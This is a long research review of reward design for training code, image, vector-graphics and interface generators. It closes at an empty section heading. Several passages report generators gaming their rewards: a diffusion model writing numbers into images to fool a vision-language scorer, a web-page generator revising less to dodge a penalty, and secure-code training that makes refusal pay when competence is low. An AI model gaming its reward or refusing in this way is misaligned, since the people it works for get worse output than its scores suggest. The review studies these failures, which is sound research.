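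This leaves a smaller incentive to refuse. A generator that writes secure code with probability p earns an average reward of p for trying, so refusing earns more whenever p is below 0.8. Other training tasks discourage refusal by rewarding useful answers to harmless security questions and programs that pass tests. Liu, Diwan and colleagues report that the trained model refused fewer legitimate requests and kept its coding ability.

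Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, closed the gap by comparing each program with one that the generator wrote before training. Their reward is

r = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The format score is 1 if the code is in the required wrapper. The security score is 2 if a trained detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, and it drops to −2 for large deviations. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the program's structure is to the original's.

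An empty program in the right format scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. A vulnerable program of normal length scores 2, and a secure one with a similarity of 0.8 scores 7.6. The length penalty alone would put the empty program 1 point below the vulnerable one, and the multiplication widens the gap to 5 points. But a program of normal length that does the wrong thing can still score well, because the reward doesn't involve running any tests.

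### What security training costs in correctness

Earlier work taught secure coding from examples, without a reward. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) built SafeCoder, which trains on pairs of functions from before and after a security fix, mixed with ordinary instruction-following examples. The training makes the secure version more likely and the vulnerable one less likely.

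For Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the share of secure programs rose from 69.9% with ordinary examples alone to 90.9% with SafeCoder. Correct answers on HumanEval, the short programming tasks on which HumanEval+ builds, fell from 48.3% to 46.1%. But on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, they rose from 32.0% to 37.6%. All six models tested lost between 0.9 and 2.7 points on HumanEval. Of the five models other than Phi-2, four barely changed on MBPP and one lost 2.7 points. The evidence that SafeCoder reduces correctness is therefore weak, and it depends on the choice of tasks.

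Wu and colleagues applied SafeCoder to a version of CodeLlama and two newer Qwen models, and got much larger changes in both directions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 79.9% to 62.1% on HumanEval+, while CodeLlama-7B rose from 26.0% to 34.9%. They started from models already trained to follow instructions, whereas He and colleagues started from models without that training. SafeCoder's ordinary examples may have been better than CodeLlama's earlier training data and worse than Qwen's. If so, Qwen would have lost correctness even without the security pairs. Training Qwen on the ordinary examples alone would show how much of the fall was due to the security pairs.

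Qwen's loss was avoidable. The reward that compares programs with the generator's earlier ones raised the same model's score on HumanEval+ to 82.7% and its average share of secure programs on two security benchmarks from 47.6% to 54.0%. Functionality on those two benchmarks fell by about one point. *Secure-Instruct* (2025), which also trains on examples, reports that CodeLlama-7B reached 35.6% on HumanEval, higher than both the original model and the SafeCoder version.

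### Rewards for appearance

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model as both critic and source of reward for web pages. The critic receives the request, the code and three screenshots taken about a second apart, and returns a visual score. The reward multiplies this score by a length factor, which is 1 for outputs under 12,000 tokens and falls to zero at 14,000. The reward is also zero if any required screenshot is invalid, so that code can't score well by looking plausible if it fails to render. The share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to about 80% during training.

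ReLook's generator can also get comments from the critic and revise its page before submitting it. The researchers first penalised revisions that scored lower than the previous version, but the generator avoided the penalty by revising less often, and its revisions did not improve. They replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps a revision only if it beats the best score so far, and allows up to ten attempts in each round. Because the critic scores each attempt only once, some revisions may be kept because they happened to score high.

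After training, Li and colleagues measured appearance with a different model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and function with unit and end-to-end tests. In a blind comparison of 100 tasks, human raters preferred ReLook's page to the original model's on 50 and the original's on 20. They didn't measure maintainability directly. One benchmark, Web-Bench, could reflect it indirectly, because each project consists of 20 tasks in sequence and rigid code from an early task could make a later one harder, but a failed test doesn't show whether rigid code was the cause.

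A judge's score for a single page can be erratic, so *UI2Code^N* compares pages instead. The generator writes several pages for the same target screenshot, and a vision-language model compares them in pairs. Each page that renders gets a reward of 1, plus 1 for each page it beats and ½ for each tie. A page that doesn't render gets −1. For example, if one of four pages doesn't render and there are no ties, the other three get 3, 2 and 1. When the task is to improve an existing page, a revision that matches the target less well than the original gets 0.

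According to the conference slides for *UI2Code^N*, rewards based on absolute scores could make the model worse, while comparisons were more reliable. Comparisons make the visual reward less noisy, but it still measures only appearance. When the judge can't distinguish the flexible shop page from the fixed one, the two tie, however hard one is to change. The main measurements after training were also visual. Human raters judged the quality of edits and structural fidelity, but neither these ratings nor the visual measurements tested how easily someone could modify the code.

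Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, trained AesCoder on a broader reward, a weighted sum of three scores. A program first checks the page's basic syntax and gives 1 or −1. If the page passes, GPT-5 scores a screenshot out of 100 for how well the page follows the request and how attractive and coherent it is. An agent then tries a list of actions, such as clicking buttons, and counts those that work.

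This makes the reward depend on interaction as well as appearance, so a good-looking page with buttons that don't work cannot score highly. The researchers then evaluated AesCoder on their own web-design benchmark, which covers static and interactive aesthetics, and on a benchmark of data plots. Neither the reward nor the web-design benchmark measures maintainability.

### How to combine several rewards

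A quality dimension can be included in a summed reward and still have little effect on the total. AesCoder's screenshot score can vary by tens of points, while its count of working actions varies by only a few. A hypothetical group of four pages illustrates the effect this could have if the weights were equal. The syntax reward is the same for all four, so it doesn't affect how they compare.

| Page | Appearance (0–100) | Working actions (0–3) | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
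|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| B | 88 | 3 | 0.94 | 2.42 |
| C | 72 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.78 |
| D | 68 | 0 | −1.22 | −1.99 |

When the procedure computes the advantage from the sum of the two scores, page A gets the largest advantage, although none of its actions work. Page B looks almost as good and works completely, but its three working actions count for less than four points of appearance. As *Decomposer* (2026) explains, the reward with the larger spread can dominate the sum even if the designer meant every reward to count. A designer can correct this by adjusting the weights, but the spreads change as the generator improves, so weights that suited the start of training may not suit the end.

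The last column follows *GDPO* (2026), which normalises each reward within the group before adding them. (The full method also rescales the results across the batch.) Page B now wins clearly. *GDPO* gives another reason for this order. Ordinary normalisation gives a pair of outputs the same advantages whether they score 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so an output that earns two rewards gets no more advantage than one that earns a single reward. Normalising the rewards separately gives the output that earns two rewards twice the advantage.

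If the appearance scores of four pages differ by only a tenth of a point, separate normalisation divides by their tiny standard deviation and turns what may be judging noise into a full-sized advantage. A reward that is identical for the whole group has no influence under either method. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) added a security score to a score for function, but its analyser found no security faults in the small evaluation. If the programs in training were equally clean, the security score could not have taught the generator anything.

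Rewards can also overlap. *CorrGRPO* (2026) trains generators with separate rewards for valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing the tests, where each step depends on the one before. Its normalisation accounts for correlations among the rewards. Its largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved the most problems in a LeetCode set (24.1%). Its smallest, with half a billion, had the highest efficiency score (67.9%), which is the share of eligible programs that ran faster than a reference solution. If only correct programs are eligible, a small model may score well because the problems it solves are easy, so the difference between the two models need not reflect a trade-off between correctness and efficiency.

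*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using correctness as a gate where possible, so that a program earns rewards for secondary goals only if it works. But a gate gives no credit for doing better than it requires, and if every output in a group fails, the generator gets no guidance. ReLook's developers reduced the second problem by telling the generator to write code that a browser could render.

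A reward that adds scores together or uses one as a gate can protect only the qualities that somebody has scored, while a constraint on how far the model may change can also protect qualities that nobody thought to score. SVEN, the method that preceded SafeCoder, penalises the model for choosing different words from the original model. Jingxuan He and colleagues tried eight strengths of this penalty and found that settings with better security had worse correctness. SafeCoder did better on both by mixing ordinary examples into the training.

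Wu and colleagues' reward includes a narrower constraint, a term for similarity to earlier programs. When they removed it, functionality fell by 5.6 points and the share of secure programs rose by 2.0. Staying close to the old structure preserved working code but seems to have ruled out some repairs. It would also preserve the structure of a badly organised program.

### Faster programs and the choice of measure

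Speed is harder to reward than security because measurements of it are noisy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained code models on programming-contest problems. The original tests took an average of 0.088 seconds, so short that small timing errors could hide the difference between a fast program and a slow one. Timings were even less reliable on the machines that ran the training, where rerunning unchanged code moved its rank among human solutions by an average of 41 percentile points.

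With the original tests, adding a simple reward for short running times had little effect. The share of programs that were both correct and at least as fast as the median human solution rose by at most 5% in relative terms, and correctness changed by between −1% and +3%. The researchers then wrote larger tests and timed programs on isolated servers, which allowed the generator to learn from the speed reward. The same reward now raised the share of fast, correct programs by 15% but lowered correctness by 2% to 4%.

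Better reward designs avoided most of this loss, for example by rewarding speed only when a program was correct, or by ranking each program against human solutions instead of rewarding raw time. In the strongest configurations, the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the human median rose from 18.0% to 31.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 30.7% to 50.4% for Meta's CWM 32B, while correctness stayed stable.

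Part of such a gain can come from scoring a model by a criterion close to its reward. For some of these configurations, the ranking against human solutions is such a criterion. Chambon and colleagues also compared programs in pairs on a different benchmark, LiveCodeBench, where CWM 32B trained for speed won up to 83% of the comparisons with the version trained only for correctness. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be confined to the ranking.

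REAL has a clearer example of a measure that favours the model trained on it. Yao and colleagues compared their detector with security tests as the source of the quality reward. On the general security tasks, the detector found no faults in 82.9% of the programs from the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the detector, and in 47.0% of those from the model trained with the tests. The same detector had supplied the first model's reward, and scoring both models with the security tests as well would have shown how much of the gap was real. The detector-trained model also passed more functional tests (75.6% against 63.4%), which did not involve the detector.

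Kadam found a similar pattern in his experiments. With equal numbers of calls, the training methods clearly beat best-of-n sampling only on the issue counts from their own analyzers.

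## Images, vector graphics and interface designs optimised for appearance

Developers train image generators on automatic scores using much the same methods as for code. An ordinary digital image is a grid of pixels, so a viewer can in principle see everything in it. If a model draws two wolves when the user asked for four, anyone with the prompt can count them, and a score misses the mistake only if it doesn't measure agreement with the prompt. A logo or an app screen in a design program is more like code, because the file stores shapes, groups and layout rules, and files with very different structures can produce the same picture.

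### Training image models for beauty

A diffusion model makes an image by removing random noise in steps, guided by a text prompt. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treated each step as an action and rewarded the model only for the finished image. In one experiment the reward came from the LAION aesthetics predictor, which had learned from 176,000 human ratings to score images from 1 to 10. The images with the highest ratings were mostly artworks. After training on prompts about 45 common animals, the model, Stable Diffusion, made artistic drawings instead of the naturalistic pictures it had made before. This change is a loss if the user wants a photograph rather than an illustration.

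A second experiment rewarded agreement with the prompt, measured by the similarity between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the picture. The pictures came to match prompts about animals riding bikes or washing dishes much better, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like, although no one had requested that style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing chores may appear more often in cartoons than in photographs in the original training data, or that the vision-language model may recognise simple drawings more easily. The reward itself would favour cartoons only in the second case.

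When the prompts specified a number of animals, the image generator exploited the reward by writing the number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The vision-language model scoring the images treated the text as evidence of the correct count, but a person would notice the mistake at once.

Black and colleagues did not study overoptimisation systematically. For each method, they chose by eye the last version before the images deteriorated, so most of their published pictures show the style change without the later collapse.

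### Realism and agreement with the prompt

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, measured such side effects separately. They trained two sizes of the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards. One was HPS, a model that predicts which images people prefer. Another used an object detector to check that the picture contained what the prompt asked for. A third, described below, penalised malformed objects. GPT-4o then rated images from each version on a separate set of prompts:

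| Generator | Training reward | Agreement with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| | Preference | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| | Preference and objects | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| | Preference and malformations | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| | Preference | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
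| | Preference and objects | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| | Preference and malformations | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training the larger generator on preference alone made its images more attractive but less realistic, and they matched the prompt slightly less well. The same training raised all three scores for the smaller generator, probably because its first images had many faults that hurt every score, while the larger model had more realism to lose. Similarly, when generators revised web pages to match a screenshot, the pages with the best first drafts tended to get worse.

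The larger generator's loss of realism was avoidable. Adding the object detector to the preference reward gave better results than preference alone on all three measures, including aesthetics. Hong and colleagues still found over-saturated colours and distorted objects in images from generators trained on both rewards.

The distortions persisted because the rewards barely penalised them. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one faultless image and one showing a fault such as a bent tennis racket or an extra limb. HPS scored the faultless image higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. The researchers then built a reward to detect such faults, defined as the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. This reward was right for 80% of the pairs, though they had tuned the wording of the question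 on about 200 examples of this kind.

Adding this reward to the preference reward raised the larger generator's realism score from 0.475 to 0.661 and lowered its aesthetics score from 0.653 to 0.582, which is still above the untrained model's score. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. It is uncertain whether people would find these images less beautiful, because GPT-4o may give vivid colours higher scores.

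The results for agreement with the prompt also depend on the measure. When the smaller generator was trained on preference, its scores from the object detector and another model of prompt agreement fell, but GPT-4o's rating of agreement ended higher than before training. GPT-4o rated images made from different prompts, some of which require general knowledge, such as knowing that a picture of the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should show mooncakes. A generator could get better at these prompts while getting worse at placing objects.

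Long training makes the damage worse. A survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), describes rewards that keep rising late in training while artefacts appear and colours become over-saturated. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) traces this partly to normalisation. Common image rewards give nearly identical scores to pictures made from the same prompt, so normalising the scores magnifies tiny differences, and training mostly optimises details that may not matter to anyone.

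Optimising for a target other than beauty can also make images worse. In *GARDO* (2025), a generator trained to produce legible text got higher scores from text-recognition software as its pictures got worse.

### Why variety disappears

Variety is a property of a set of images, so a reward that scores each image separately cannot measure it. If one picture of a dog scores 8 and nine different ones each score 7, a generator that maximises its average reward will make the first picture every time. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) gives this explanation for generators that drew nearly identical characters from similar viewpoints after training on human preferences.

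*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) measures variety with LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look to a person. It averages this distance over images from the same prompt and, separately, over all images. The second average can reveal features repeated across prompts, such as the same sunset behind every animal.

An evaluator can test whether a given score requires a loss in other qualities by training generators with different methods until their scores match, then comparing those qualities. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) did this at an aesthetic score of about 7. Images from two earlier methods, including that of Black and colleagues, had much the same style, background and sunlight, while the paper's own method produced more varied images that matched their prompts better. This suggests that much of the loss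 was avoidable, although the new method's developers chose the example pictures. *iADD* (2026) reports a similar result for the prompt "a dog washing dishes". Two earlier methods made the picture more cartoonish as the reward rose, while the paper's own method kept it photorealistic.

### Training on two image scores without weights

*POCA* (2026) trains generators to draw attractive images with correctly spelled text, without adding the two scores together. For each prompt it compares a group of images on both scores, as in this invented example:

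| Image of a shop sign | Spelling (0–10) | Aesthetics (0–10) | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | Encouraged |
| B | 6 | 8 | Encouraged |
| C | 7 | 4 | Ignored |
| D | 5 | 3 | Discouraged |

Images A and B are on the group's Pareto frontier. Image D is worse than every other image on both quality dimensions. Image C is worse than A but better than D, so the method sets its advantage to zero.

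This procedure depends on both scores being sound. If the aesthetics score favours garish colours, the most garish image in the group will be on the frontier even if its sign is badly misspelled. Early stopping, which ends training before the images collapse, doesn't fix the scores either. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) criticises it for leaving the causes of reward hacking in place.

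### Vector files with the same picture

An SVG file describes a picture as a list of shapes, which a browser or design program draws one on top of another. Designers use such vector files because they can move or recolour individual parts of the picture. Vectorization software converts an ordinary image into a vector file.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Pixels, Different Documents*, show why comparing pictures cannot measure how easy a vector file is to edit. A shape that lies under others affects the colour of a pixel in proportion to

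T = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

where each a is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which one of the shapes above covers that pixel. If any of them covers it completely, T is zero. Changing the lower shape at that pixel then has no effect on the picture, so training that compares pixels learns nothing about it there. A designer who moves the upper shape may find a hole underneath. Grouping shapes so that one click selects them all doesn't change the picture either. As with the two shop pages, a measure that uses the picture alone cannot tell such files apart.

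Zhu and colleagues therefore tested editability with 635 editing tasks, such as moving a part by 20 pixels, deleting it or changing its colour, and compared twelve vectorization methods. A file passes a task if software can make the edit correctly, without disturbing the rest of the picture, using a selection that takes no more than a set number of clicks. A more lenient test lets the software select all the fragments of a part, however many clicks a person would need.

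Depending on the set of drawings, 64% to 88% of the tasks that passed the lenient test failed with one click when the part consisted of several shapes, compared with 6% to 40% when it was a single shape. In one drawing, the original file stored a part as a single group, but four conversions split it into 14 to 81 pieces. The commercial tool Ideogram reproduced pictures more accurately than VTracer, an open tool that traces the outlines of coloured regions, but had no clear advantage in one-click edits. When designers made the edits themselves, higher pixel accuracy was not associated with less effort.

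The one-click test still does not measure the work of finding where to click. Its pass mark is also debatable. On 76 sampled edits, its results matched one designer's judgements 82% of the time when the designer judged leniently and 73% of the time when they judged strictly.

### Fidelity, file length and ease of editing

These comparisons between tools don't reveal what happens when training pushes one model towards higher fidelity. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, provide some evidence. They first trained vision-language models on pairs of images and SVG files. They then rewarded the models for files whose rendered pictures matched the target, with a further reward for short files:

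length reward = 1 − (max(0, L − L₀/2) / L₀)²

Here L is the file's length, L₀ is the original's length, and the reward can't go below −1. A file half as long as the original gets the full reward of 1, one of equal length gets 0.75, and one 50% longer gets 0.

| Method | Pixel error | Length relative to the original, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| VTracer | 4.25 | 12,900 longer |
| LIVE | 2.22 | 18,300 longer |
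| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, examples only | 8.60 | 2,800 longer |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with the rewards | 4.01 | 248 longer |

LIVE, which fits shapes to the image step by step, has the lowest error but produces very long files. Training the language model more than halved its error and removed nearly all the excess length from its files. The training also targeted shorter files, so the reduction in length was not simply a side effect of visual feedback. But the two improvements may also share a cause. Rodriguez and colleagues note that models without access to their rendered output can get stuck in loops, and repeated code makes a file longer without improving the picture.

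They describe the resulting files as editable and illustrate the claim, but their benchmark measures only the pictures and the length of the files. Length is a weak substitute for an editing test, because a file can be hard to edit when it has too few pieces as well as when it has too many. *Structural Evaluation Metrics for SVG Generation via Leave-One-Out Analysis* (2026) made about 1,500 edits per model and checked whether each one stayed within the intended part of the picture. The original source files had the lowest precision. Export software had merged separate objects into single outlines to save space, so a designer couldn't change one object without affecting another.

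Other studies use human participants. For *Hierarchical SVG Tokenization* (2026), eight professionals opened generated files in Adobe Illustrator and rated how convenient it was to select and edit the parts. *Compositional SVG Generation via VLM-Driven Hierarchical Semantic Parsing* (2026) timed edits and measured the error in the edited picture. Its system groups shapes by the object they depict. When the researchers extracted single objects, these groups had an error of 0.0174, compared with 0.0227 for VTracer's fragments under the best possible grouping. The two systems' whole pictures had comparable fidelity, which suggests that good structure doesn't have to reduce fidelity much.

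Computer-aided design raises the same question, because a program for a metal bracket can place a hole relative to an edge or at fixed coordinates. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to such programs, but they tested it only on SVG.

### When the preview misleads the critic

A visual critic judges a rendered picture, so its scores also depend on the renderer. In *GameUIAgent*, Zeng, An and colleagues (2026) found that the renderer had a large effect on scores in a system that designs game screens. A language model writes a structured description of the screen, which software converts into an editable Figma file. GPT-4o scores a preview from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and the generator then tries to improve the two weakest.

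Zeng and colleagues rendered the same 27 designs in three ways. With solid colours only, the average score was 4.42. Adding gradients and shadows lowered it to 3.44, because overlapping elements that had blended together in flat colours now stood out. The third version kept the gradients and simulated Figma's automatic layout, which moved the overlapping elements apart, and the average rose to 5.96.

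The problem with the designs was the overlaps, and at least some of those came from a preview that ignored automatic layout. A developer who saw only the first two scores would blame the gradients instead. No preview combined flat colours with the corrected layout, so it is unknown whether gradients help once the layout is right.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem affects their comparison of generators. DeepSeek V3's designs scored 8.0 when rendered in Figma, while those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini scored 6.4 and 6.7 when rendered as simpler previews. The difference in renderer alone could explain a gap of about that size.

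The harsher preview was nevertheless more useful for revision. The refinement loop produced no average gain with flat colours, but with gradients it raised the mean score of 28 designs from 5.93 to 6.89, perhaps because GPT-4o could see the overlaps. No design ended with a lower score, because the loop returns the version that GPT-4o scored highest.

Across five set-ups, designs that started with higher scores gained less (correlation −0.96). Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a quality ceiling, but the loop's stopping rule must explain part of the pattern, because a design that starts at 7.5 or above gets no revision.

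Some structural changes hardly affected the score. When the researchers removed a worked example from the generator's prompt, the designs had 38% fewer elements and 42% less colour diversity, but the average score fell only from 8.0 to 7.9. Here too the two scores came from different renderers, and a simpler design isn't necessarily worse. No human designers rated the screens, and when three vision-language models scored 20 of them, their scores barely agreed.

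### What designers correct

In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026) asked 21 professional designers to respond to generated web pages by choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, marking a region and commenting on it, or editing the page in the design program Sketch. A language model revised the pages according to the comments and marks. Six researchers then compared pairs of pages without knowing which one the designers had preferred or improved.

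| Feedback | Examples collected | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Comments on marked regions | 181 | 63.6% |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% |

When designers chose between two pages, agreement was no better than chance. An automatic filter had already removed the worst pages, so designers often had to choose between two pages with different flaws. If the total is hard to find on both of two checkout pages, a vote for either one does not record that flaw, but a designer who edits the page can enlarge or move the total. The designers' comments covered text size and how clearly a page shows what is most important, among other things.

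The same designers supplied the votes and the corrections, so the study doesn't compare professionals with the public. The pairs also differed in difficulty, since it is easier to agree that an edited page is better than its original than to choose between two unrelated pages.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to train a web-page generator. According to the six researchers, marked regions and direct edits improved the generator's pages, while comments and votes made no clear difference. Trained with a reward model built from only 181 marked-up pages, plus automatically labelled pairs, the open model Qwen3-Coder produced pages that the researchers preferred to GPT-5's.

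This training did not teach the generator to write code that is easier to change, because the reward model receives only one screenshot and a description of the page. Even the edited Sketch files were converted to images before training, so the reward model could learn nothing from a designer who only reorganised a page's layers. The designers also said that they get feedback from usability studies in their jobs. Wu and colleagues expect that the critic would have to operate the running app to learn from such studies.

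## Code quality in longer projects and in everyday use

A real program goes through far more changes than the ten or fifteen rounds in the longest revision experiments. Small losses in quality could build up over those changes, or developers could notice and repair them. Studies of longer projects and everyday work can show which happens, but they do not isolate feedback on one quality dimension. They show which qualities decline and which hold up when speed and passing tests are rewarded most visibly.

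### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, on 36 programming problems that arrive in instalments called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. At later checkpoints, it must make the tool support JavaScript and C++, recognise the structure of code, make automatic fixes, and handle three more languages. An agent that has scattered Python-specific code through the tool must then rewrite much of it. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but never the tests. The standard prompt calls for a program that fully meets the specification and includes the words "That is all you need to do".

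Two scores track the state of the code. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions, the named blocks that each do one job. Every function has a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of all functions' mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has five functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each, and one with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a combined mass of 80 and the large one has a mass of 200, so erosion is 200/280, or 71%. The other score, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

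Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent wrote nearly the same code separately for each of seven command-line options.

Human programmers' code also deteriorates. In a comparison set of 473 open-source Python projects, erosion rose in 53% of those with enough history, and verbosity rose in 68%. The agents' programs and the human projects differ more clearly in their average levels. Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the human projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the human projects. Erosion also grew five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but the steps are hard to compare. A checkpoint adds a whole feature to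 a small, new program, while successive samples from a large, mature project may share most of their code.

Orlanski and colleagues based the wasteful patterns partly on habits they had seen in agents, which may exaggerate the gap in verbosity. But the patterns don't explain why verbosity grew over the checkpoints, because duplication nearly doubled while the density of pattern matches barely changed.

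Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with what that checkpoint cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted the cost better (0.50). Within three to eight checkpoints, a badly organised program was therefore not an obvious obstacle to the agents, though it might be to a human maintainer. GPT-5.5 wrote both the most correct and the tidiest code of the 15 models, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints and having the lowest erosion and verbosity.

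### What quality instructions changed

Orlanski and colleagues then tried two prompts that asked for better code. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and trivial wrappers. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy the code.

| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
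|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Both prompts produced tidier code with all three models, but the code generally still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. The prompts seem to have changed how the agents wrote new code more than how they dealt with existing code.

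The anti-slop prompt in this comparison targets tidiness but not correctness. With the prompt, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at 18 checkpoints, compared with 29 without it. Tests from earlier checkpoints still apply at later ones, so a single early mistake may account for several of the 11 lost checkpoints. GPT-5.3 Codex had the same success rate with and without the prompt.

In Kadam's experiment, by contrast, asking for good code increased the number of analyzer warnings. The results may differ because the anti-slop prompt names specific habits, several of them close to what the erosion and verbosity scores count.

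### Projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted it, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each project's adoption from when a Cursor settings file first appeared in it.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences design because a plain before-and-after comparison would include changes that would have happened without Cursor. The design removes the change seen in similar projects that did not use Cursor. If an adopting project goes from 100 analyzer warnings to 150, while similar projects go from 100 to 115, the estimated effect is the increase from 115 to 150, or about 30%.

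He, Miller and colleagues matched each project that adopted Cursor with three that had not, choosing projects with the same main programming language and similar recent activity. They fitted a model to the months without Cursor in both groups, used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, and compared the prediction with what happened.

The gain in speed was brief. Commits (recorded batches of code changes) rose by about 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings from the analyzer SonarQube rose by 30% on average and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

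Warnings and complexity were totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as a project grows. In a second model of how size, speed and quality affect one another over time, growth explained most of both increases. Cursor no longer had a detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in projects developing in a similar way. Cursor users therefore seem to have accumulated warnings mainly by writing more code, and their code also seems to have been somewhat more complex.

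The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have developed alike without Cursor. They followed similar paths before adoption, but something else could have changed at the same time. A team might install Cursor because it is about to build a large feature, which would make the project more complex anyway. A settings file also shows only that somebody tried Cursor, not that the team kept using it. When the researchers looked only at projects where the people who edited these files made at least 80% of the commits, warnings and complexity increased more, as we would expect if Cursor caused the increases. Some projects in both groups probably used other AI tools, so the estimates compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with programming without AI.

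The decline in code quality may have slowed later work, since increases in warnings and complexity tended to precede months with fewer new lines. But the researchers estimate that complexity would have to increase several-fold to cancel the gain in speed from Cursor. They think many developers probably grew frustrated and stopped using the tool. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

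### What happens to the issues that AI commits introduce

Project totals don't show which changes caused the warnings. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, traced them to single commits. They collected 302,579 commits that five AI assistants had visibly written or co-written in 6,299 public projects. They ran static analyzers on the changed files as they stood just before and after each commit, then checked whether each new issue was still in the project's latest version.

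About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, such as a block that catches every error and ignores it. In the latest versions of the code, 22.7% of the issues remained.

The same commits also fixed 439,817 existing code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. The counting rule may make this result look better than it is, because a new issue counted only if it was on a line the commit had changed, while an old issue counted as fixed if it disappeared from anywhere in the file. Even under this rule, the commits introduced more correctness and security problems than they fixed, with about 1.5 security problems introduced for each one fixed.

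Issues more than nine months old were about as likely to remain (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). If developers removed issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would be left. Developers may fix or overwrite most issues soon after they appear and rarely return to the rest, although the age groups also come from different mixes of tools and projects. The number of surviving issues had passed 100,000 by February 2026, but that number grows whenever assistants write more code, even if its quality stays the same.

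Liu, Widyasari and colleagues did not compare these figures with figures for human commits, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, which would make any sample of supposedly human code unreliable. The study shows that some problems introduced by AI last, but it does not show whether they last longer than problems introduced by people.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

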